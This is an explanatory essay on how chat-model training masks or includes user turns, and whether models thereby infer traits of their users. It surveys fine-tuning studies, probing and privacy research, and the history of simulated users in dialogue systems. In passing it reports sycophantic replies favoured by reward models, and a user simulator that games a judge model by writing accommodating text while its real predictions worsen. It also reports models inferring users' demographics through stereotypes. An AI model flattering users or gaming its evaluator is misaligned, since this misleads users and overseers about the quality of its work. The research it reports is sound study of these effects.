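# What Chat Models Learn About Their Users from Predicting What Users Say

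## How conversations enter the training of a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developer has tuned to answer people's messages. Like any language model, it takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until those probabilities fit the training text.

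Some of that text is conversation, and a model that trains on it may learn to predict the human's words as well as the assistant's. It is hard to predict what people will say without learning something about how they write, what they already know, and what they hope to hear. Whether chat models do learn this, and whether it changes how they treat their users, depends first on how they are trained, because the stages of training handle the human's words very differently.

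### One conversation as one string

In a short exchange about a rented flat, a tenant writes, "My landlord kept my deposit. Is that legal?" and the model answers, "It depends. Did he give a reason?" The tenant replies, "He says I scratched the floor," and the model answers, "Then ask him for photographs and a repair bill." The tenant's two messages are user turns and the model's two are assistant turns.

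Software joins these messages into a single string before the model receives them, using a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. In a common template described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), every message begins with an opening marker and the name of a role, and ends with a closing marker. The tenant's conversation starts with an opening marker, the word "user", the tenant's first eight words and a closing marker. Then come another opening marker, the word "assistant", seven words of reply and a closing marker, and so on. A third role, "system", holds instructions from the developer. To get a reply from a finished model, the software ends the string with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues until it produces a closing marker.

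### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building the small open model SmolLM3, reports that the model was trained on 11 trillion tokens. At each position, the model predicts the next token and receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty per token, which is called the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the average penalty is the same as if the model had been choosing among twenty equally likely tokens.

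During pretraining, a model is trained to predict every speaker's words. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives a pretraining objective for its new architecture in which every token after the first in a document contributes to the loss. Web text includes many conversations, such as forum threads, interviews and posted chat logs. If the tenant's conversation were on a web page in the training data, the model would have to predict "He says I scratched the floor" just as it predicts the advice that follows.

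Pretraining alone produces a base model, which does not take the assistant's side of a conversation by default. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This continuation is reasonable because some texts are lists of questions.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which they train the base model further on large amounts of text from areas they care about, such as code or reasoning. This text can include conversations already formatted for chat. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with strengths in code, describes a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 131,000. In that stage, the developers included some of their fine-tuning data, namely records of models carrying out long tasks with tools. The report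 does not mention excluding user turns from the loss at that stage. If the ordinary pretraining loss applied, the model was trained to predict the user's side of those records before fine-tuning began. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) states that, for its own models, only fine-tuning restricts the loss to assistant tokens.

### Fine-tuning and the loss mask

Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model. Developers gather conversations in which the assistant turns are good, put them through the chat template, and train with the same next-token loss as before. The usual change is a loss mask, a rule that excludes some tokens from what the model must predict. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, gave a standard formula for it:

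L = − Σⱼ wⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading all the tokens before it. The weight wⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant turn and 0 otherwise. A weight of 0 removes the penalty for that token but leaves the token in the string, so the model still reads the tenant's words when it predicts the reply.

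Two versions of the mask are common. One counts every assistant turn in a conversation, and the other counts only the last. If each word of the example is one token and the markers are left aside, the weights come out like this:

| Part of the string | Pretraining | All assistant turns | Last assistant turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's question about the deposit (8 words) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's question about the reason (7 words) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
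| Tenant's reply about the floor (6 words) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's advice about photographs (9 words) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words that count | 30 | 16 | 9 |

Developers who use the last-turn mask can still train the model on its earlier replies. They can cut the conversation off after the model's first reply and use the shortened copy as another training example, in which "It depends. Did he give a reason?" is the last assistant turn. They usually train the model on the closing marker as well, because it has to learn when to stop.

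The choice between the two masks matters most for models that write out private reasoning before they answer. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains that the software removes the reasoning behind a reply from the string before the next turn. A single training pass over one string therefore can't match the model's input in use, because the string must include the first reply's reasoning when the model learns that reply but omit it when the model learns the second. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, the Mellum 2 variant that answers directly trains on all assistant turns, while the reasoning variant trains only on the last turn, using up to five shortened copies of each conversation.

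According to Hugging Face, developers mask user turns because a model trained without the mask learns to autocomplete user queries, which they don't want it to do. Masking raised SmolLM3's scores by a few points on most benchmarks. It helped most on a test of following precise instructions, probably because the model became less likely to restate the prompt.

Most of the documents from 2025 and 2026 that state their practice report masking user turns in fine-tuning, including those for Mellum 2, SmolLM3 and the models in *Safety Mid-Training*. Lambert treats this as the normal method. These are open or academic models, though, and Lambert also says that companies often keep cutting-edge research hidden, so we can reasonably guess, but not confirm, that the largest commercial chat models do the same. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026)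 reverses the mask, keeping the chat template but computing the loss only on user turns, which produces a model that writes the human's part. The models in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also write the human's part.

### Ratings and rewards

In reinforcement learning, which is usually the last stage, the model writes replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from an automatic check. Mellum 2's developers used only prompts whose answers a program could verify, for example by running unit tests on code.

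For a message like the tenant's no such check exists, and developers turn to human judgment. People compare two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r such that the scores reproduce the choices. In the usual form, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

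P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the model produces two candidate replies to the line about the scratched floor. One is the advice about photographs. The other is "That's outrageous, you did nothing wrong," although the tenant never denied scratching the floor. If the reward model scores the second reply one point higher, it predicts that people would choose that reply over the first 73 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning will push the chat model towards it.

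The model isn't trained to predict the user's words at this stage either. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the reinforcement-learning loss counts only tokens that the model produced. People instead influence the model by judging its responses. The judge is often a paid annotator rather than the person who wrote the message, although a company can also collect ratings from its users or treat a user's follow-up message as a kind of rating.

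### Predicting, reading and approval

A model can learn about users by predicting their turns, by reading their turns to predict good replies, and by being rewarded for replies that people approve of. Arguments about chat models often conflate these three ways of learning, but the differences considerably affect what we should expect a model to know.

Training a model to predict what a person writes next favors representations of anything that affects that writing, whether or not it is relevant to the model's reply. For example, a tenant's spelling, temper and likely next question all help predict the tenant's next message.

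A chat model learns a narrower range of things from reading users' messages than from predicting them. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* explains that, in its own architecture, masked user tokens still update the model's internal state, and corrections from errors in the assistant's words flow back through those updates. Ordinary chat models work in broadly the same way. If the model gives "photographs" too low a probability in the reply, training can change how it processes "scratched" in the user's message, because that processing fed into the prediction. The model therefore learns whatever in the user's turn helps predict the replies in the training data. Fine-tuning rewards it for distinguishing tenants from landlords if the replies treat them differently, but not for distinguishing cheerful tenants from gloomy ones if the replies treat them alike.

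Training on approval instead rewards the model for learning whatever about the user predicts whether a reply will be approved. When the judge checks the facts, this matches what makes a reply correct. But it can also be the user's wish to hear, for example, that their landlord is in the wrong.

A loss mask in fine-tuning blocks only the first of these, and only from that point on. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of a base model that has already been trained on trillions of tokens to predict every writer and speaker in its data. The mask stops further training on predicting users but doesn't erase what the model has already learned. How much of that survives in the finished chat model has to be measured.

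### Experiments that count the user's words

Turning off the mask and looking at what changes might show the effect of predicting what users say. Several groups have taken the first step, turning off the mask.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave prompt tokens the same weight as reply tokens in training, leaving out only the template's markers. They called the method instruction modelling. It helped much more on some datasets than on others. With one set of 13,533 examples, it raised a Llama 2 model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges open-ended replies, from 4.4 to 9.8 per cent. With LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at 33 per cent. The gains were largest where long prompts went with short answers, or where there were few examples. Their explanation has little to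 do with users. They suggest that a model trained only on a small stock of short answers soon memorises them, and that training on the prompts as well reduces this. Their models did fit the training data less closely and new data better.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried prompt weights between 0 and 1. They trained two Llama models on three datasets with ten different weights, for sixty runs in total, and tested each run on thirteen benchmarks. They found no significant effect for the two datasets with long answers. For the dataset with short answers, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with a fitted optimum of about 0.24. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already let customers set a prompt weight, with a default of 0.01, but withdrew the setting in January 2024 for no known reason.

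Huerta-Enochian and Ko made that short-answer dataset, however, by reversing a long-answer one. The prompt now contains the old answer, about 160 tokens long on average, and the model has to predict the short instruction that originally produced it. A weight on "prompt" tokens in this dataset therefore mostly trains the model to predict answers. This may be why scores on the benchmarks that call for long replies kept improving up to full weight, and it makes the result a poor guide to what happens when a model is trained to predict users.

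Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how to weight prompts and responses in the training loss, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, did not give the best average score in any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. A weight of 1 on both gave the best score in one pairing. The best setting for each pairing beat the conventional one by 6.55 per cent on average, with gains from 0.45 to 20.25 per cent.

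These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and the best of 35 will look good even if the settings hardly differ. Masking also did better than the headline result implies. When they looked at each benchmark separately, the best setting had a prompt weight above zero in 43 of 75 cases and a prompt weight of zero in the other 32, although only 5 of the 35 settings used zero. With a prompt weight of zero, lowering the response weight from 1 to 0.4 only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, so some of the winning settings are ordinary masking with a rescaled loss.

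One of their findings is slightly relevant to users. In many cases, a model trained only on prompts, with no weight on the responses, followed instructions better than its base model. Learning to predict requests seems to teach a model something about responding to them.

None of the three studies set out to measure what the models infer about the people writing. They report scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, translation and instruction following. Chatterjee and colleagues also examine how their weights change the probabilities that models give to prompts, but this shows how well a model predicts a prompt, not what it assumes about the author. Many of the "user" turns in these datasets also did not come from users. An OpenAI model wrote the 52,000 prompts and answers in the Alpaca set, and other collections consist of older language-processing tasks rephrased as instructions. Learning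 to predict such prompts would teach a model how datasets are phrased.

*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a Llama model on film dialogue to speak as one of the characters. One version was trained with the loss on the character's final turn only, and the other with the loss on everything, including the other speaker's lines and both biographies. A judge model then had to pick the character's biography out of three. When the judge saw the dialogue but not the other speaker's biography, it was right 78.2 per cent of the time for both versions. The version trained only on the final turn copied slightly fewer rare words from its character's biography. The test did not measure what the model had learned about the other speaker.

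Zeng and colleagues come closest to making the missing measurement. Their assistant, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, drafts a reply and then writes a prediction of the user's reaction. If it predicts dissatisfaction, it revises the draft before sending it. During training, a larger Qwen model plays the user and reacts to each draft, and the assistant is penalized for every token of that reaction it failed to predict. The assistant is also trained with reinforcement learning to succeed at the task. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with the same prompts and reward but without the prediction penalty.

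Both assistants read the user's messages and were rewarded for satisfying the task, but only the one trained with the prediction penalty became much better at anticipating the user. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between predicted and actual replies was 43.8 with the penalty and 12.8 without it on coding tasks, 35.8 and 15.8 on writing tasks, and 19.7 and 14.0 on mathematics. At least in this setting, reading users' messages and being rewarded for the task did not produce the skill that direct practice at prediction did. Task scores improved less, from 77.8 to 79.6 on mathematics and from 47.0 to 51.1 on coding. These gains are not large relative to their standard errors, but adding the penalty raised the score in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues made.

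The user was another language model following a script, so some of the gain in overlap may come from learning that model's turns of phrase. Zeng and colleagues say that a study with human users is the most important next step.

### Looking inside the model

A chat model in normal use does not write the user's next message, but it may still make inferences about the user that affect its replies. These inferences are its user model, and even a perfect score on predicting users' replies would not fully measure them. To find them, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token on the way to its prediction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activations. For example, one could train a probe on conversations with known tenants and landlords, then test whether it can tell the two groups apart in new conversations.

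A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the reply changes. For instance, they can push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with landlords. If a question about a withheld deposit now gets advice on how to justify keeping the money, then the model had been using information about who was asking to form its answer.

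## Why predicting a user's words could teach a model about the user

A fairly simple argument suggests that a chat model will end up with a user model even if its developer never tried to give it one. It has four premises:

1. Training includes predicting what users write.
2. A model predicts this better if it infers who is writing.
3. The inference survives later training in which developers mask the user's turns.
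4. The assistant's replies draw on the inference.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, a model might work out that a tenant is frightened and still give the advice it gives everyone. Researchers have repeatedly shown that language models can infer things about writers, but they have hardly tested whether chat models do so because they were trained to predict what users say.

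Pretraining teaches a model to predict a great deal of text by people asking for help, although most of them were writing to other people and not to a chatbot. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 blog post about an experiment on guessing authors' traits, distinguishes the author of any text from the user in a chat. It suggests that fine-tuning gives the current user a special role, and that the model makes assumptions about that user that it doesn't make about people in general. If so, what a model learns from forum posts may not fully apply to messages in a chat template.

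### What the inference is worth

An invented example shows how inferring what kind of person is writing could help a model predict their words. Suppose half of a model's users are novices and half are experts. Eight per cent of novices and 2 per cent of experts send a certain message. Later, novices correct the assistant 10 per cent of the time and experts 40 per cent. Expertise is the only link between the message and the corrections.

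Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone who sent the message is a novice:

P(novice | message) = (0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

The probability of an expert is therefore 0.2. A model that ignores the message forecasts a correction with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. A model that uses the message forecasts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is also how often corrections really follow it. In nats, the unit of the training penalty, the two forecasts compare like this:

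| What the user does | How often | Penalty if the forecast was 0.25 | Penalty if the forecast was 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant | 0.16 | 1.386 | 1.833 |
| Does not correct it | 0.84 | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| Average | | 0.4635 | 0.4397 |

The better forecast costs more when a correction does come. It still wins on average, by about 0.024 nats.

That saving is tiny next to the average loss of a model with a perplexity of 20, which is about 3 nats per token. Only 5 per cent of users send this message, so averaged over all conversations the saving is nearer to 0.001 nats per forecast. We should expect a model to learn about grammar, vocabulary and topic long before it learns about expertise, and a small model trained on little data may never learn about expertise at all. But a gain this small can matter if it recurs in enough places. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens, and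 the same guess about expertise also helps to predict the user's jargon and next question.

The model in this example doesn't need to represent novices and experts, though. Corrections follow this message 16 per cent of the time, and a model that had only memorized that frequency would reduce its loss by the same 0.024 nats. Models may be able to predict users' words from surface cues alone, without representing the user.

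Memorizing takes more capacity as cues multiply. With 1,000 possible messages and 1,000 later behaviors, a model would need a million frequencies to link every message directly to every behavior. If expertise is all that connects them, it needs only 4,000: the rate of each message and each behavior among novices and among experts. Inferring expertise also lets the model combine cues that it has never seen together. If the same user sends a second message that novices are also four times as likely to send, and the two messages are otherwise unrelated, the odds that the user is a novice become sixteen to one. The probability of a novice rises to 0.94, and the predicted chance of a correction falls to about 0.12. So a model with limited capacity has some reason to track something like expertise, but what it tracks might be only a running score of novice-sounding words.

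### Language models as models of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is the best-known defense of the richer reading. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

In a toy experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token recovered the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When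 Andreas started the network from the average activations for type-A articles, 89 per cent of its output was consistent with a type-A author.

In this small world, only the author's type links one proposition to the next, so predicting the text and inferring the author are almost the same task. Real text has many other regularities to learn, so Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although the network never saw a star rating. That unit alone could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

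In both experiments, the network infers what a writer is like and then continues as that writer. A chat model has to infer something about one speaker and use it in the words of another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, offers a partial explanation of how this could happen. It argues that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. Predicting a forum answer well presumably depends on who asked the question. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

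Their theory is about the Assistant, however, and doesn't settle what happens to the model's picture of the human. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who points out that post-training tunes only the Assistant persona. The model's habits of inferring things about the other speaker may stay as they were after pretraining, or they may weaken from disuse.

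Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, say that predicting a person's next words means modelling how that person thinks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next turn in a collection of everyday conversations. Ordinary training on the human turns raised the average log-probability of the real next turn from −3.56 to −1.72. It reached −1.24 when the model first wrote out its reasoning and the training rewarded reasoning that made the real turn more likely.

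Much of the first improvement probably comes from learning the style of the collection. The further gain from reasoning suggests that the model also had something to work out. In one example, a mother is talking to a sick child. The model that reasoned predicted she would offer to call the doctor and stay at home, while the other predicted she would suggest that the child perhaps go to the doctor. But the experiment doesn't distinguish working out a person from working out a situation.

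### Guessing traits from text

More direct evidence comes from asking a model about an author. *Language Models Model Us* tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer the traits of several hundred people from their profiles on a dating site, using an average of 300 words per person. The model identified gender correctly 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a baseline that used only how common each group was. It was right 82 per cent of the time on ethnicity and 79 per cent on college education, against 60 and 56 per cent for the baseline.

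It did badly on sexuality and age. Its accuracy on sexuality was 67 per cent, while the baseline's was 93 per cent because nearly everyone in the sample was straight. It could tell people over 30 from younger people somewhat better than chance, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they scored slightly worse than the baseline's. Its accuracy on gender fell only from 90 to 88 per cent without the profiles that contained gendered words, and was 80 per cent on student essays about set topics.

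In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine models could guess eight traits of the people behind 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to about 98 per cent for sex. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. Larger models did better, with Llama 2 scoring 51 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent at 70 billion. After a commercial tool removed all the place names and other identifying details it could find, GPT-4 still got location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86.

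These scores slightly overstate the models' ability. Staab and colleagues took the profiles from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They used their own readings of each profile as the correct answers, and kept only those they were quite certain of. The test therefore leaves out people whose details a careful human reader couldn't confidently infer.

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used messages that people had written to a chatbot. It used the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated their demographics and had Llama 3.3 guess these from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal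 for country and gender was in the first 5 per cent of a history. The filter covered statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so mentions of local places may explain some of the success with country.

The model's mistakes reveal more than its scores. It took technical topics as a sign that a user was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, and fluent English as a sign of an American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Prediction training favors this kind of guess. In the novice example, one in five people who sent the message was an expert, and the model would guess that each of them was a novice.

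*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) looked at people whose writing style is unusual for their age. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered an exam question about happiness. The youngest wrote the most formal answer, and the oldest wrote a casual one about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the students. Accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 23 per cent for DeepSeek V4, with chance at 33 per cent. The three weakest models attributed the teenager's answer to an adult at least 80 per cent of the time. When the models had no list of ages to choose from, even Claude Fable 5 guessed the teenager's age to within about three years in only 26 per cent of trials.

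Several recent models mistook formality for age in three texts chosen to mislead them, though three such texts are not enough to estimate how often models err in general. Adding a sentence to remind the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points, but the three weakest models didn't detectably improve.

Evidence from inside the model is open to a similar doubt. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. But a probe can score well just by detecting what the wording already reveals. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, by testing how well the input text alone predicts the same things. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text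 itself largely explained others. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on explicit cues failed on beliefs that a model had formed from natural conversation.

Models seem able to infer a writer's traits from text, often through crude associations. It is less clear that they do this without being asked, for example by guessing a tenant's age while answering a question about a deposit.

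### What masking leaves behind

Fine-tuning with the user's turns masked could damage the inference along the way, because the loss no longer penalizes bad predictions of the user.

Marks and colleagues collect evidence that most of what a model learned in pretraining stays in place. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the chat model made from it, which suggests that the features have kept roughly the same meanings. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may mostly find features that survive from pretraining because those are the easiest to interpret. The evidence also doesn't show whether features about the other speaker in a conversation survive as well as the rest.

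*Flipping the Dialogue*, however, reports that assistants simulate users poorly when prompted to. Gandhi and colleagues gave their model the same task of writing the next human turn, but rewarded it when another language model judged its attempt to be close to the real one. The judge's scores rose steadily, while the average log-probability the model assigned to the real turns fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned first. The model had learned to write long, accommodating replies that the judge scored highly. So reinforcement learning can make a model worse at predicting what people say, even when its only task is to write their words.

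Writing like a user and inferring things about a user are different skills. A chat model could lose the ability to write in the casual, abrupt style of real messages and still infer that the user is a novice. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests chat models by having them write the user's next message. It treats a poor message as evidence about the model's most likely output, not as proof that the model has learned nothing about how users respond.

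### Whether the replies use it, and where it came from

Even if an inference about the user survives, the model might not use it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers amplified a model's features for traits such as sarcasm and sycophancy. These features respond to people who display the trait in pretraining text, and amplifying them makes the assistant display it too. What a model learned about people can therefore affect how the assistant behaves. But in these experiments the assistant takes on the trait itself, whereas using a model of the user would require it to represent someone else's trait and adapt its reply accordingly.

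In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the assistant uses its predictions to revise drafts that the user would probably dislike. When an assistant's first program failed its tests, the version that had practised predicting the user eventually scored 46.2 out of 100, compared with 40.5 for the version that had not. On writing tasks, the version with this practice also needed 17 per cent fewer replies from the simulated user. However, the experiment's software forces the assistant to consult its prediction, which ordinary chat software does not do.

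If we found a chat model inferring users' expertise and adjusting its replies, the four premises would explain this. A simpler explanation would be that the model could have learned to infer expertise just from predicting the replies, since people explain things differently to novices and experts.

In the novice example, suppose good replies define their terms for 90 per cent of novices and 20 per cent of experts. Without using the message, a model forecasts a definition with probability 0.55. With it, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the same calculation as before shows that using the message lowers the average loss by 0.095 nats. That is about four times the reduction from predicting the user's correction, and a loss mask doesn't affect it. If the training replies treated novices and experts alike, there would be no reduction. I chose these numbers freely, so the ratio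 means little, but they show that masked training can encourage a model to learn about the user just as strongly as training on the user's words.

The same reasoning applies to pretraining. If a model learns from a forum thread that the person asking is a beginner, it may learn this by predicting the answers rather than the beginner's own words.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a small demonstration that a model can learn to condition on a word by reading it, without being trained to predict it. The paper's models saw an invented marker word throughout a training corpus, with the loss masked wherever the marker was the next token, and still learned to condition on it. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, they also behaved more safely under ordinary prompts than a version trained without the mask, for reasons that remain unclear. However, a marker word is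 much easier to recognize than a person's expertise.

### An experiment that would separate them

The way to tell these explanations apart is to train the same model with and without loss on the user's turns, and to do so on two kinds of data. In one kind, the replies differ between two groups of users. In the other, the replies are the same for both groups, although the groups still write differently. The explanations then disagree about when the model will learn to tell the groups apart:

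| | Replies differ by group | Replies are the same for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| User turns count in the loss | Both explanations expect it to learn | It learns only if predicting users teaches it |
| User turns masked | It learns only if reading users teaches it | Neither explanation expects it to learn |

Probes and steering could show whether each model had learned the distinction. Researchers could then test whether the models use it in their replies by giving those trained on uniform replies a few examples of replies that suit each group. If predicting users' words helps, the model trained to do so should need fewer examples to learn to adapt its replies.

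No published study seems to have run this comparison. Shi et al. and Chatterjee et al. varied the loss on prompts but measured task performance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) describes a model trained on users' words so that it can forecast where a conversation will need clarification. The paper calls the general effects of masking mixed.

*Repairs in a Block World* (2024) uses 795 dialogues in which a person tells a simulated robot which of ten blocks to move and where to put it, and corrects the robot when it makes a mistake. It fine-tuned two models that process both images and text, once with loss on the user's turns and the final answer, and once with loss on the final answer only. After a correction, the models trained with loss on the user's turns picked the right block 32 and 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47 and 54 per cent for those trained on the final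 answer only. On first instructions, the models trained with loss on the user's turns did better, at 36 and 24 per cent compared with 33 and 19 per cent.

For understanding corrections, learning to predict the user's words worked less well than just reading them. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn more about users by predicting them, but the test measured whether models could tell which block a person meant, not what sort of person was speaking. Both models had also been pretrained, so even the masked versions had already had plenty of practice predicting people. A clean comparison would need models trained from scratch, which is practical if they are small. A good starting point would be Andreas's encyclopedia, with a second speaker added to reply to each author.

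## Simulated users in dialogue systems, 1997 to 2019

From 1997 on, researchers working on telephone booking systems deliberately built programs to predict what a caller would do next, whereas anything a chat model infers about its users is a by-product of training on text. The researchers compared the predictions with recordings of real callers and published the errors. Papers from those years often call such a program a "user model", but "simulated user" is clearer because the program stands in for the person.

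### Why booking systems needed simulated users

In a telephone booking system, a speech recognizer turned the caller's voice into words, and a parser turned the words into a dialogue act, which has a type and usually a slot and a value. "I want to go to London" became "give information, destination, London". A component called the dialogue manager then chose the system's next act using a rule called a policy.

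Good policies were hard to write. A system can check a destination with a separate question, "Your destination is London, is that correct?", which adds a turn. Or it can include the check in its next question by asking what date the caller wants to go to London. This implicit confirmation is quicker, but if the recognizer misheard the city, the caller has to interrupt and correct the mistake. Designers mostly made such choices by hand and tested a few versions on people.

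Reinforcement learning could in principle find a policy by trial and error, but it needed far more conversations than anyone had recorded. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) estimates that a typical collection held about a thousand dialogues, while even a trivial task could have more than 100,000 combinations of situation and system act. Between 1998 and 2002, several groups still learned policies directly from recordings by counting how often each act led from one situation to another. Such policies could only use acts that an earlier system had already tried.

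A simulated user gets around both limits. Researchers train it on the few recordings they have, then let the dialogue manager practise on it for as long as they like, including with moves that no real system has made. But the simulator must then predict how people would react to moves that nobody in the recordings faced.

### One caller, several simulators

Suppose a caller wants to fly from Boston to London on 14 November, and the system begins by asking for the departure city.

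Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator in 1997. Their bigram model predicts the user's act a_u from the system's last act a_s and nothing else:

P(a_u | a_s) = (times a_u followed a_s) / (times a_s occurred)

If the system asked for the departure city 200 times in the recordings and callers gave one 120 times, the simulator gives one with probability 0.6. It has no memory of its earlier answers. In an example from the 2006 survey, the simulated caller gives New York as its departure city and, one question later, as its destination. If ten cities were equally common in the recordings, this would happen in one conversation out of ten, and a simulated caller asked again for its departure city would name a different one nine times out of ten.

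The same group soon restricted the model to sensible pairs of question and answer, so the simulated caller could no longer answer "Yes" to "Where are you flying from?" In this version, known as the Levin model, a question about the departure city has two main parameters. One is the probability that the caller gives that city, which represents how cooperative the caller is. The other is the probability that the caller volunteers some number of other details, such as the destination, and it represents how much initiative the caller takes. Each answer still depends only on the last question, so a caller who has said Boston can later say New York.

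Around 2000, Scheffler and Young gave the simulated caller a goal, in the form of a table with entries such as Boston, London and 14 November, which stayed fixed throughout the call. They also drew a network of every path a conversation could take. At some junctions the path depended on the goal. At others it was chosen at random, with probabilities estimated from recordings, for instance to determine whether the caller mumbled something unintelligible. The simulated callers took about as long as real ones to complete their tasks and succeeded about as often. However, somebody had to draw most of the network by hand for each new task.

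Pietquin's 2004 model avoids the network. It keeps Levin's short list of probabilities and makes them depend on the goal and on a simple memory:

P(gives departure city | asked for it, goal, memory)

Each entry in the goal has a priority, which determines how readily the simulated caller will give it up, and a counter, which records how many times the caller has already supplied it. The probability of hanging up can depend on the counter, so a caller who is asked for the departure city a fourth time still answers "Boston" but may also hang up. Pietquin chose all the probabilities by common sense and did not compare the results with real dialogues.

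In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, added an agenda, a stack of the acts that the caller still has to perform. The simulator fills the stack from the goal, takes one or more acts off the top at each turn, and pushes new ones on in response to the system. Their own illustration is a search for a bar. For the Boston flight, the stack might develop like this:

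| Place in stack | Before the caller's first turn | Before the second | Before the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Give departure: Boston | Correct departure: Boston | Confirm: yes |
| 2 | Give destination: London | Give time: morning | Give time: morning |
| 3 | Give date: 14 November | Give date: 14 November | Give date: 14 November |
| 4 | Ask for flight number | Ask for flight number | Ask for flight number |
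| 5 | Ask for price | Ask for price | Ask for price |
| Bottom | Say goodbye | Say goodbye | Say goodbye |

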